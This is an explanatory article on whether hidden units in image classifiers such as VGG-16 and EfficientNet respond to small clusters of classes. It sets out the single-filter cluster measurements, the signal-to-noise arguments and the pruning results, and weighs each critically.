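# Do single units in image classifiers specialise in small clusters of classes?

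## Image classifiers, their units and what class preference means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called labels, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Since the early 2010s, the usual classifier has been a convolutional neural network, which is a stack of layers that each contain many small computing elements. Training adjusts the elements' numerical settings using thousands or millions of labelled pictures.

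The people who build an image classifier choose its labels and architecture, but training determines what each unit in the middle layers responds to. Researchers find that many of these units in trained networks are more active for images of some classes than for images of others. They disagree about what this preference means.

A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output, and a unit is one element of a hidden layer. Units are filters in a convolutional layer and nodes in a fully connected layer or a transformer layer.

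### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

A filter is a small set of weights, usually a 3-by-3 square, which the layer applies at every position of the grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1 measures how strongly the brightness rises from left to right. On a patch of a grey picture with values of 0.1 in the left column, 0.5 in the middle and 0.9 on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. On the mirror image it is −2.4. Real filters also extend through the depth of their input, so a 3-by-3 filter on a colour picture has 27 weights, and one that takes its input from a layer of 512 filters has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608.

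A simple non-linear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, 2.4 stays and −2.4 becomes 0. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and the activations at all positions form a new grid, the filter's feature map. Pooling then shrinks the map. Max-pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height. The next layer's filters run over these smaller maps, so each of their 3-by-3 squares covers a larger part of the original picture.

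At the end of the stack stands a fully connected layer, in which every incoming number has a weight to every label. For label $j$ the network computes

$$h_j = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, a_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$-th incoming activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to label $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The sum $h_j$ is the output field of label $j$. A last step, the softmax, turns the output fields into probabilities without changing their order, so the label with the largest field is the network's answer. After a ReLU no $a_k$ is negative. A unit that feeds this layer therefore pushes a label up if its weight to that label is positive and down if the weight is negative, and it can push several labels up at once.

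VGG-16, the network in which the recent argument about clusters of labels began, follows this plan. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, describe 13 convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, with five max-poolings among them, followed by three fully connected layers. The first layer has 64 filters and the last convolutional layer has 512, with 4,224 across all 13. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, train the network on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, the five poolings reduce the feature map of each of the 512 filters in layer 13 to a single number per picture. The trained network labels about 94% of new pictures correctly.

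Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network a batch of pictures, compares the outputs with the correct labels, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes all the weights slightly. The labels are used only at the output, so output units are class-selective by definition. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore exclude the output layer from their measurements in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Hidden units are not class-selective by definition, so their selectivity has to be measured.

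### The datasets and the networks

Nearly all the evidence comes from three collections of pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 pictures, and the test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 from each class. The classes do not overlap; for example, pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks.

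CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures. Its makers sorted the classes into 20 superclasses of five. For example, "large carnivores" has bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf, and "household electrical devices" has clock, computer keyboard, lamp, telephone and television. The superclasses loosely follow human categories. One groups mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, although Krizhevsky acknowledges that they are not really either. Classes in the same superclass need not look alike, as with lamps and keyboards, so if units do respond to groups of labels, those groups may not match the superclasses.

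ImageNet is much larger. Its usual version has 1,000 classes and well over a million training photographs from Flickr and other search engines. This version comes from a competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no class contains another. For example, the list could not include both "dog" and a breed of dog. Each photograph has one correct label. Because there are so many classes and some are so alike, researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

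Besides VGG-16, three kinds of network matter for the argument:

- ResNet, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet.
- EfficientNet, from Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, is a family of convolutional networks that grow in depth, width and picture size together, starting from a small model, B0, that an automated search found.
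- The vision transformer, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into patches, treats them as a language model treats words, and alternates attention layers, which mix information between patches, with small fully connected networks.

The networks differ considerably in size and accuracy. VGG-16 has 138 million weights. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million and classifies 77.1% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than a 50-layer ResNet with five times as many weights. The largest vision transformer, pretrained on about 300 million other images, reached 88.55% on ImageNet, 94.55% on CIFAR-100 and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. A rule about single units that held only in VGG-16 would describe only an old, inefficient design, so it matters whether the rule also holds in the other three networks.

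### Measuring a unit's preference

The simplest way to find out whether a unit prefers some classes is to average its activity class by class. For a filter, one first averages the feature map, so that each picture $x$ gives a single activation $a(x)$. One then averages over all $N_c$ test pictures of class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \,\in\, c} a(x).$$

On CIFAR-10, this gives ten averages per unit, one per class, over 1,000 pictures each. A unit has a class preference if its ten averages differ, and its favourite class is the one with the largest average.

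To compare the strength of units' preferences, researchers use a single score borrowed from neuroscience. Physiologists have long scored single nerve cells by comparing their responses to two kinds of stimulus. *Neural computations in the foveal and peripheral visual fields during active search* uses a typical score for cells that respond differently to faces and houses, $(R_{\text{face}} - R_{\text{house}})/(R_{\text{face}} + R_{\text{house}})$, where each $R$ is the cell's activity above its resting level. To count as face-selective, a cell had to respond at least 30% more strongly to faces than to houses, which means a score of at least about 0.13.

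Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, carried the idea over to deep networks. They had no pair of categories fixed in advance, so they set the favourite class against the average of all the others. The class selectivity index of a unit is

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation for the favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activation across the remaining classes. Suppose that a unit in a CIFAR-10 network has a mean activation of 2 for ships and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Then $\mu_{\max} = 2$, $\mu_{-\max} = 0$ and SI = (2 − 0)/(2 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value. A unit that is equally active for all ten classes has an index of 0. The scale of the activations cancels out, so a faint unit can score as high as a strong one.

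For a dead unit, which is never active, the index would be zero divided by zero. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the index is 0 instead.

Morcos and colleagues computed the index in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose with depth in both networks trained on photographs. They also pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, so the index does not measure all the information in a unit.

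The index describes what makes a unit active. Tzach and colleagues, physicists at Bar-Ilan University, measure a later stage, the output fields that a single unit produces on each label. They arrange these fields in a table, here called the single-unit matrix. The two quantities can differ, since a unit may be active mostly for ships and still have positive weights to several labels.

### Four answers

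What, then, does a hidden unit respond to? The literature has four answers.

- Each unit narrows the choice to a few labels, about three of ten in CIFAR-10 according to Tzach and colleagues and about two of a hundred in CIFAR-100 according to *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (2023), and many such units together single out the right one.
- Some units stand for one label, like the "grandmother neuron" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.
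- Units have class preferences, but these matter little for the task, since Morcos and colleagues found that switching off a highly selective unit generally did no more damage than switching off an unselective one.
- Units detect visual features, such as curves at a particular angle, and appear to prefer certain classes because pictures of those classes contain the feature more often.

These answers are closer than they sound. A unit that detects wheels in a CIFAR-10 network would be active for automobiles and trucks and little else, so anyone who recorded only its average activity per label would report a cluster of two labels. If the dataset had no trucks, the same unit would look like an automobile unit. Telling the answers apart in such a case requires knowing how the unit responds to pictures of wheels that belong to neither class, which averages over labels cannot show.

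Other cases are harder to explain by a shared feature. Tzach and colleagues illustrate their clusters with a filter that favours labels 1, 5 and 8. If they kept the dataset's own numbering, which starts at 0, those are automobile, dog and ship. The three may share some texture or colour, or the filter may be a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report that research on both brains and artificial networks has found polysemantic units, along with some that resemble grandmother neurons. Many interpretability researchers now favour superposition as the explanation for polysemantic units. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share them.

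### Why the answer matters

A common way to explain a network is to collect the pictures that activate each unit most strongly and name the unit based on them. This works well if units represent single labels or clear features. If a unit responds to three labels, a name based on the strongest one leaves out most of what the unit does. And if class preference has little to do with the unit's role, the name may be accurate but explain nothing. Morcos and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own results and warned that methods that rely on highly selective units may be misleading.

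The meaning of class preference has its clearest practical consequences in pruning, the permanent removal of weights or units to make a network smaller and faster. Tzach and colleagues removed about 150 of the 512 filters in layer 13 of VGG-16 at random, and accuracy stayed at about 94%. They attribute this to the clusters. Ten labels can form 120 different groups of three, and about 350 filters are enough to cover these groups almost evenly, so every label keeps filters that favour it. If this explanation is right, someone who prunes a network should check that no label loses too many of these filters. However, the result does not confirm the explanation, because a layer with many interchangeable filters of any kind would also survive random removal. If class preference is a by-product, a cruder criterion may work better, such as the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which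 earlier work found to predict the filter's importance. Morcos and colleagues compared that sum with class selectivity and found no correlation in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network.

Trust is the broadest reason. He, Achterberg and colleagues say that judging whether a network is fair, reliable and robust requires, among other things, being able to interpret it. Suppose that a classifier recognises ships largely by the water around them. It may have excellent test accuracy, since most ships in the test pictures are afloat, but it will fail on a ship in dry dock. An inspector who knows that a certain unit responds to water can predict this failure, but will miss it if they believe the unit stands for "ship". *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) uses the same index to study whether strong class preferences make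 a network more or less fragile when its input changes, by training networks to have more or less selective units.

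## The view that each filter narrows the choice to a few labels

Tzach and colleagues measure how much a single filter, acting alone, raises or lowers the output field of each label. In the usual account of deep networks, early layers detect edges and other small patterns, and later layers combine these into larger shapes typical of a class. Tzach and colleagues object that this account neither defines the features nor provides a way to measure how they build up from layer to layer.

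Ido Kanter and his colleagues find that a typical filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 raises the fields of about three of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, mainly for pictures that belong to one of those three. Kanter, who initiated the study, said in a statement from Bar-Ilan University that each filter recognises "a small cluster of images".

### Measuring one filter at a time

The procedure has three stages:

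1. Train the whole network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Keep the first $m$ layers, freeze their weights, and attach a readout layer, which is a new fully connected layer that runs straight from layer $m$ to the ten labels. Train only this new layer.
3. Set all the readout weights to zero except those that come from one filter. Show the network the 10,000 test pictures and record the ten output fields for each.

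Tzach and colleagues leave out the output units' constant term $b_j$ because it is much larger than one filter's contribution and would hide that contribution. Accuracy is the same without the term.

They repeat the second stage at layers 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13, each of which ends in max-pooling. A filter in layer 2 has a 16 by 16 feature map after pooling, and so 256 weights to each label, while a filter in layer 13 passes on a single number and has one weight to each label.

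The second stage is an established technique. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as the "linear classifier probe" and found that a weighted sum separates the classes increasingly well in deeper layers. Rising readout accuracy is therefore expected on any view of what the units do. The evidence for clusters comes from the third stage.

The obvious way to test a single filter is to classify pictures with it alone, taking the label with the largest of its ten fields as the output. Each filter in layer 13 then gives a single label whatever the picture shows, and most filters in earlier layers give only one or a few. A layer 13 filter passes on one number that is never negative, and the readout layer multiplies it by ten fixed weights, so the largest field always belongs to the label with the largest weight.

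But the size of the fields still depends on the picture. A filter whose answer is always "automobile" may give that answer with a strong field for some classes and a field near zero for others. The single-unit matrix records these sizes. For filter $k$, its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x \,\in\, i} h_j^{(k)}(x),$$

where the sum runs over the 1,000 test pictures of label $i$, and $h_j^{(k)}(x)$ is the output field on label $j$ when only filter $k$ is connected. Tzach and colleagues divide the matrix by its largest entry, so that the new maximum is 1. They then replace every entry above 0.3 with 1 and every other entry with 0.

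To find the clusters, a program moves down the diagonal of this black-and-white matrix. The first diagonal entry equal to 1 starts a cluster. The next label with a 1 on the diagonal joins if its entries with every member, in both directions, are also 1. Otherwise, it is left for a later cluster. Any leftover 1s are noise elements. Reordering the rows and columns to put members next to each other then makes each cluster appear as a solid block.

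The result can depend on the order in which the program visits the labels. One order might give a cluster of three and a cluster of one, while another gives two pairs. Tzach and colleagues say this is very rare, and they got the same averages when they reversed the order.

### A filter for automobiles, dogs and ships

The matrix of the layer-13 filter that favours labels 1, 5 and 8 has nine large entries, which are exactly those whose row and column are both among these labels. The clustering program numbers the labels from 0, so they are automobile, dog and ship.

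Some invented numbers show how such a block comes about. Suppose that the filter's average activation is 2.0 for automobiles, 1.5 for dogs, 1.8 for ships and 0.05 for cats. Suppose also that its readout weights are 0.50 to automobile, 0.40 to dog, 0.45 to ship and −0.10 to cat. In layer 13 each entry is the average activation for the row's label times the weight to the column's label:

| True label | Field on automobile | Field on dog | Field on ship | Field on cat |
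|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| dog | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| ship | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| cat | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The largest entry is already 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Nine entries exceed 0.3. The program starts a cluster with automobile, then adds dog and then ship, with nothing left over. If the other six labels behave like cat, the filter has one cluster of three labels and no noise elements.

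In the first row, a picture of an automobile raises the field for ship almost as much as the field for automobile, so the filter alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. In the last row, a picture of a cat leaves all the fields near zero, so strong fields on the three labels are good evidence that the picture shows one of them.

On average, the real filters of layer 13 behave much like this. When the picture's label is in a filter's cluster, the fields on the labels outside the cluster are slightly negative. When the picture's label is not in the cluster, all ten fields are about a hundred times weaker than the fields on the cluster's labels in the first case.

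A strong response from a filter with a smaller cluster leaves fewer possible labels, and a filter that favoured all ten labels equally would not help the network choose between them. Tzach and colleagues describe the ideal as a filter with ten separate clusters of one label each, which could classify every picture on its own. They consider this unattainable because the classes are not linearly separable.

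Filters in earlier layers look messier. One filter in layer 10 has six noise elements and four clusters: airplane, deer and truck; automobile, bird and dog; horse alone; and ship alone. In layers 2 and 4, a filter's matrix typically has a few columns that are almost entirely above the threshold. Such a filter pushes up the same one or two labels for nearly every picture, so its strong fields give little information about what the picture shows.

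### From layer 2 to layer 13

Averages over four separately trained copies of VGG-16 give the following picture:

| Layer | Filters | Readout accuracy | Noise elements per filter | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.725 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.852 | 18.3 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.931 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.62 |
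| 13 | 512 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.88 |

In layer 13, 67% of the clusters have three labels, 19% have two and 12% have four. Only 0.4% have one label, which would correspond to a filter for a single class.

Tzach and colleagues describe the clusters as getting sharper with depth. The noise falls, but the clusters grow slightly, from about two labels in layer 2 to nearly three in layer 13. The published cluster sizes imply that about 30% of the above-threshold entries in layer 2 belong to a cluster, compared with 40% in layer 7, 73% in layer 10 and 85% in layer 13.

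Even the fall in noise holds only for layers that end in a pooling step. Noise typically jumps in the layers just after pooling, such as layers 8 and 11. Tzach and colleagues suggest that the filters then rearrange their clusters over the next few layers.

Accuracy follows the noise only loosely. Between layers 4 and 7, the noise falls by almost two-thirds and accuracy rises by eight percentage points, as the account predicts. Between layers 7 and 13, the noise falls by three-quarters, but accuracy rises by less than one point. Layer 10 has several clusters per filter and more than twice the noise of layer 13, yet it supports the same accuracy, so 94% accuracy does not require one cluster per filter. Tzach and colleagues attribute layer 10's accuracy to its smaller clusters.

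Raising the threshold from 0.3 to as much as 0.6 changes little. Layer 13 still has one cluster per filter and the lowest noise, and noise still falls from layer to layer. How much of the pattern comes from using a threshold at all, and from multiplying activations by weights, is a separate dispute that this doesn't settle.

The clusters also cover the ten labels evenly. If each of the 512 filters in layer 13 has one cluster of about three labels, an even spread would have each label appear in about 150 clusters, and the actual counts are close to that. In layer 7, the same calculation gives about 55 clusters per label, and the counts again vary only slightly.

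The account depends on this balance. Tzach and colleagues imagine 512 noiseless filters whose clusters contain only labels 0 to 6. Each filter would provide reliable evidence about the label, but the network would perform badly because no cluster would include horse, ship or truck.

### Why broad hints add up to a sharp answer

Suppose a picture of a ship activates three filters. The first favours automobile, dog and ship, the second favours ship, airplane and frog, and the third favours ship, truck and bird. Each filter narrows the choice to three labels, and only ship is in all three clusters. If each filter adds one unit to the output field of every label in its cluster, ship has a field of 3 and the other six labels in these clusters each have a field of 1.

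Tzach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all of layer 13. They assume that every cluster has exactly three labels and every field inside a cluster has a strength of 1. About 150 filters have ship in their cluster, so a ship picture gives the ship label a total field of about 150.

Each of these filters also favours two other labels. That makes 2 × 150 = 300 units for the wrong labels, which the nine rivals share, so each rival gets about

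$$\frac{2 \times 150}{9} \approx 33.$$

The correct label therefore leads by 150 to 33, a ratio of 4.5. The other 117 or so of the 150 filters do not have a given rival in their cluster, and on average they push it slightly down. The remaining 362 filters do not have ship in their cluster and contribute very little to any label. After allowing for the negative fields, Tzach and colleagues put the ratio above 5.

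The simple calculation leaves out the noise elements. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* has formulas that include them. For a layer with $N_f$ filters, $N_c$ clusters per filter, $C_s$ labels per cluster, $n$ noise elements per filter and $N_l$ labels in the dataset,

$$\text{signal} = \frac{C_s N_c N_f}{N_l}, \qquad \text{noise}_I = \frac{C_s - 1}{N_l - 1}\,\text{signal}, \qquad \text{noise}_E = \frac{n N_f}{N_l^2}.$$

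The signal is the number of clusters that contain a given label. The internal noise, $\text{noise}_I$, is how often one particular other label appears in those clusters, and the external noise, $\text{noise}_E$, comes from the noise elements. For layer 13 of VGG-16, the formulas give a signal of about 147, an internal noise of 31 and an external noise of 8, so the signal for the correct label is about 3.8 times the total noise.

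The same calculation for the other layers gives a factor of 1.3 in layer 2, 1.4 in layer 4, 2.7 in layer 7 and 7.0 in layer 10. The rise from layer 2 to layer 7 fits the rise in accuracy, but the drop to 3.8 in layer 13 does not, since accuracy stays at 0.94 between layers 10 and 13.

Combining many coarse classifiers is a much older idea than this work. In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, gave each of ten digits a string of 15 bits and trained a separate yes-or-no function for each bit to tell one group of digits from the rest. They labelled each new picture with the digit whose string was closest to the 15 answers. Any two strings differed in at least seven places, so up to three functions could be wrong without changing the result. With one function per digit, any two strings differ in only two places, so the code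 cannot correct even one error.

This suggests why a network might do better with clusters than with specialists. In a balanced layer of 512 three-label filters, about 234 filters have exactly one of ship and truck in their cluster and so help to tell the two apart. If each filter favoured a single label, only about 102 would. The correct label's lead would then be about 51 units instead of 117, and random variation in the filters could overturn it more easily. The ratio of signal to noise doesn't reflect this advantage of clusters because it compares only averages, and specialists would look perfect by that measure since they would give a wrong label no support.

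### Why the averages do not guarantee a correct answer

The calculation describes the average ship. If a particular ship is small, seen from an odd angle or partly hidden, many of the filters that usually respond to ships may hardly respond. Tzach and colleagues acknowledge that the fields for a single picture can be far from their averages, but they expect the large number of filters to make up for this in most cases.

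A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on whether the filters fail independently. For a ship picture with truck as the rival label, about 33 filters favour both labels and cancel out. About 117 favour ship but not truck, and another 117 favour truck but not ship. On average, ship leads by 117 units. If the contribution of each of these 234 filters varied independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of one unit, the lead would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{234} \approx 15$. Truck would then overtake ship only if the lead fell almost eight standard deviations below its average, which would practically never happen.

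The real network mislabels about 6% of the test pictures. Either single filters vary several times more than this, or they tend to fail on the same pictures. Shared failures seem likely, since all the filters in layer 13 receive the same output from layer 12. If that output represents an unusual ship badly, the error affects many ship filters at once.

Dietterich and Bakiri had already pointed out that their method fails if the functions make the same mistakes. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of this in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. One of the codes they study has one classifier for every way of separating $n$ classes from the rest. With ten classes and $n = 3$, it has 120 classifiers, and any two classes fall on opposite sides in 56 of them.

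If the classifiers' errors are independent, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier falls exponentially with the number of places where the classes' codes differ. But if all classifiers that involve a given class share the same noise, adding classifiers helps only up to a point, and some excess error remains whatever code is used. The theorem does not apply directly to VGG-16, because trained filters are not separate yes-or-no classifiers, but an odd-looking ship is a natural example of noise that many ship filters would share.

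Comparing training and test pictures gives more direct evidence that the averages leave something out. A readout layer on layer 7 labels about 99.9% of the training pictures correctly, against 93.1% of the test pictures. Yet when Tzach and colleagues computed the clusters of layer 13 from training pictures, the cluster sizes and noise levels were almost the same as for test pictures. They acknowledge that one cannot deduce the near-perfect training accuracy from these statistics. The statistics may explain why a network does far better than chance, but something else determines which pictures it gets wrong.

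### VGG-6 and AVGG-16

Tzach and colleagues also examined two relatives of VGG-16, the smaller VGG-6 and the more accurate AVGG-16. VGG-6 has five convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and one fully connected layer. AVGG-16 has as many layers as VGG-16 but pools only twice, with 4-by-4 average-pooling after layer 7 and 2-by-2 max-pooling after layer 13.

Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023) designed AVGG-16 in *Enhancing the accuracies by performing pooling decisions adjacent to the output layer*. They reason that pooling choices are better made late, because each early max-pooling keeps the strongest local values, which may not be the ones that matter most at the output.

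The table below compares the three networks at the last convolutional layer. The last column gives the lead of the correct label according to the formulas above.

| Network | Accuracy | Noise elements per filter | Labels per cluster | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-6 | 0.92 | 3.14 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 2.88 | 3.8 |
| AVGG-16 | 0.955 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The more accurate networks have less noise and a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Cluster size alone does not predict accuracy. VGG-6 has smaller clusters than VGG-16 but is less accurate because, according to Tzach and colleagues, its extra noise outweighs the advantage of smaller clusters. In VGG-6, as in VGG-16, readout accuracy rises and noise falls with depth. From layer 1 to layer 5 of VGG-6, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.92 and noise falls from 18.5 to 3.14 elements per filter.

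This is fairly good evidence for a link between noise and accuracy, but it comes from only three networks, which differ in depth and pooling as well as in their clusters. A better network might have cleaner averages because its last layer separates the classes better, regardless of what its individual filters do.

AVGG-16 supports the account in another way. In VGG-16, a layer-13 filter passes on a single number, which greatly restricts the form its matrix can take. In AVGG-16, pooling leaves a 4-by-4 map, so each filter passes on 16 numbers, each with its own weights. Such a filter could have produced several separate clusters, as filters in layer 10 of VGG-16 do, but Tzach and colleagues still found one cluster per filter.

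They have no firm explanation for this preference. Their basic argument would work equally well if each filter had two or three clusters, and they suggest that training has trouble producing several clusters in one filter while keeping the noise low. The group later extended its measurements to larger sets of labels, and Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) extended them to vision transformers in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*.

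### Removing filters at random

If a label's score is a sum over many clusters, losing some filters should do little harm as long as the rest still cover the labels evenly. Removing about 150 of the 512 filters in layer 13 tested this prediction and left accuracy at about 94%. By the calculation above, with about 362 filters left, each label appears in roughly 105 clusters instead of 150, and each rival gets about 23 units instead of 33. Both numbers shrink in proportion, so the ratio stays at 4.5.

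Tzach and colleagues tried several versions of the experiment:

- They removed the filters from an already trained network with layer 13 connected directly to the output.
- They trained all layers of such a network with only about 350 filters in the last convolutional layer, again with no loss.
- They reduced layers 11, 12 and 13 to about 350 filters each, with little or no effect.
- They went on towards 120 filters, which lowered accuracy only slightly.
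- They cut layer 13 of AVGG-16 from 512 filters to 100, and accuracy stayed practically the same.

They relate these numbers to the number of possible clusters. There are only 45 possible pairs of labels but 120 possible groups of three, so a network with smaller clusters should need fewer filters. AVGG-16, with 2.5 labels per cluster, fits this expectation.

The voting argument works without every possible cluster, however, as long as each label appears equally often and no rival shares too many clusters with it. Thirty well-chosen clusters of three can put every label in nine of them and every pair of labels in exactly two, which gives the same ratio of 4.5. Extra filters help mainly by averaging out variation between pictures, so accuracy should not start to fall at 120 or 45 filters in particular.

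Others had already shown that these layers of VGG-16 have many filters to spare. On CIFAR-10, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) found that each layer with 512 filters can lose at least 60% of them without affecting accuracy, and almost 90% with some retraining. A random loss of 30% is well below both figures. The paper suggests an explanation that doesn't involve labels: the feature maps in these layers are only 4 by 4 or 2 by 2, so the filters may have hardly any spatial structure left to detect.

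A stronger test would be to remove filters unevenly across labels. If the account is right, removing 150 filters that all have ship in their cluster should hurt ship recognition much more than removing 150 at random. Tzach and colleagues say that silencing a large share of the filters for one label lowers accuracy substantially, but they give no figures. Later work by the group, including *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025), uses the clusters to choose which connections to prune.

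## The same view with more labels, other networks and transformers

With ten labels, a cluster of three covers almost a third of the possible answers. If a filter in a network with 1,000 labels still favoured a third of them, its cluster would contain more than 300 labels and narrow the choice very little. Kanter's group therefore repeated its measurements on networks with 3 to 1,000 labels, and later on vision transformers.

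### Cluster size from 3 labels to 1,000

*Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) applies the three-stage procedure to VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0. The paper uses the full CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets, as well as subsets with 3, 6 or 8 of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and 10, 20, 40 or 60 of the hundred CIFAR-100 labels.

The clusters grow very little in the last stage of EfficientNet-B0, a group of layers that ends in 1,280 filters. The last row of the table below is for ImageNet, and the other rows are for CIFAR-100 or parts of it.

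| Labels in the dataset | Accuracy | Labels per cluster | Clusters per filter | Noise elements per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.986 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.973 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 0.935 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 16.4 |
| 60 | 0.915 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.750 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1,057.7 |

The average cluster is less than three times as large when there are a hundred times as many labels. Across all its clusters, an ImageNet filter favours only about 15 of the 1,000 labels.

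Two details of the set-up weaken this result somewhat. The CIFAR networks started from an EfficientNet already trained on ImageNet, which the group then gently retrained on enlarged CIFAR pictures. Its filters had first formed to tell 1,000 classes apart, so some of their narrowness may come from that earlier training. On ImageNet itself, the group could not feasibly train readout layers on the full training set, so it split the 50,000 validation pictures into 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. That leaves 40 training pictures per label, and if the matrices come from the test pictures, as they do for CIFAR-100, each row is an average over only ten pictures.

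The noise also grows much faster than the clusters. On ImageNet, 3.5 clusters of 4.4 labels contain about 68 matrix entries, against 1,058 noise elements. Only about 6% of a filter's above-threshold entries lie inside a cluster, compared with about 85% in layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Both percentages are somewhat too low because they treat every cluster as average in size. The claim that each filter recognises a small cluster therefore describes only a small part of an ImageNet filter's above-threshold behaviour, though it can still hold if the noise is spread thinly enough over the million entries of the matrix.

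In VGG-16, the clusters stay small in layer 10 but not in layer 13. When the network has 100 labels instead of 10, the average cluster grows from 1.6 labels to 2.0 in layer 10 and from 2.2 to 7.7 in layer 13. The group bases its claim on the layer where readout accuracy stops rising, which in VGG-16 is layer 10.

The growth in layer 13 is especially clear in the CIFAR-10 subsets. With 3, 6, 8 and 10 labels, the average cluster has 1.02, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8 labels, or roughly 30% of the labels each time. With three labels, almost every filter in the layer has a cluster of one. Even with the same procedure and architecture, then, whether filters have clusters of one class or three depends on how many classes the network distinguishes.

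Test error rises roughly linearly with the number of labels. In EfficientNet-B0, each extra label adds about 0.13 percentage points, and five different choices of labels gave nearly the same slope. The group does not derive this pattern from the clusters.

### What the ratio of signal to noise compares

With $C_s$ labels per cluster, $N_c$ clusters and $n$ noise elements per filter, and $N_l$ labels in the dataset, the signal divided by the external noise is

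$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}_E} = \frac{C_s\, N_c\, N_l}{n},$$

The number of filters cancels out.

The clustering rule puts every above-threshold diagonal entry in exactly one cluster, so $C_s N_c$ is the number of such entries in a filter's matrix. The ratio therefore compares the fraction of the diagonal that lies above the threshold with the fraction of the whole matrix that consists of noise elements. If the strong entries fell at random, these fractions would be about equal, so a layer whose filters are unrelated to the correct labels would have a ratio of about 1, not 0.

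In the last stage of EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, a label appears in about 20 clusters, while any one wrong label gets about 1.4 units from noise elements. The ratio is 14.6, even though noise elements far outnumber cluster entries, because the noise is spread over 999 wrong labels.

The formula assumes that support for the wrong labels is spread evenly among them. But a picture of one breed of dog probably gives much more support to other breeds than to "teapot", and the network errs as soon as any one wrong label has more support than the correct one. The more labels there are, the less useful the average support for wrong labels is for estimating the support for the strongest one. The group expects especially large fluctuations around the averages when there are many labels.

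The internal noise, which comes from the other members of a label's own clusters, matters less as the number of labels grows. In layer 10 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, it is 0.27, compared with an external noise of 0.83 and a signal of 26.6.

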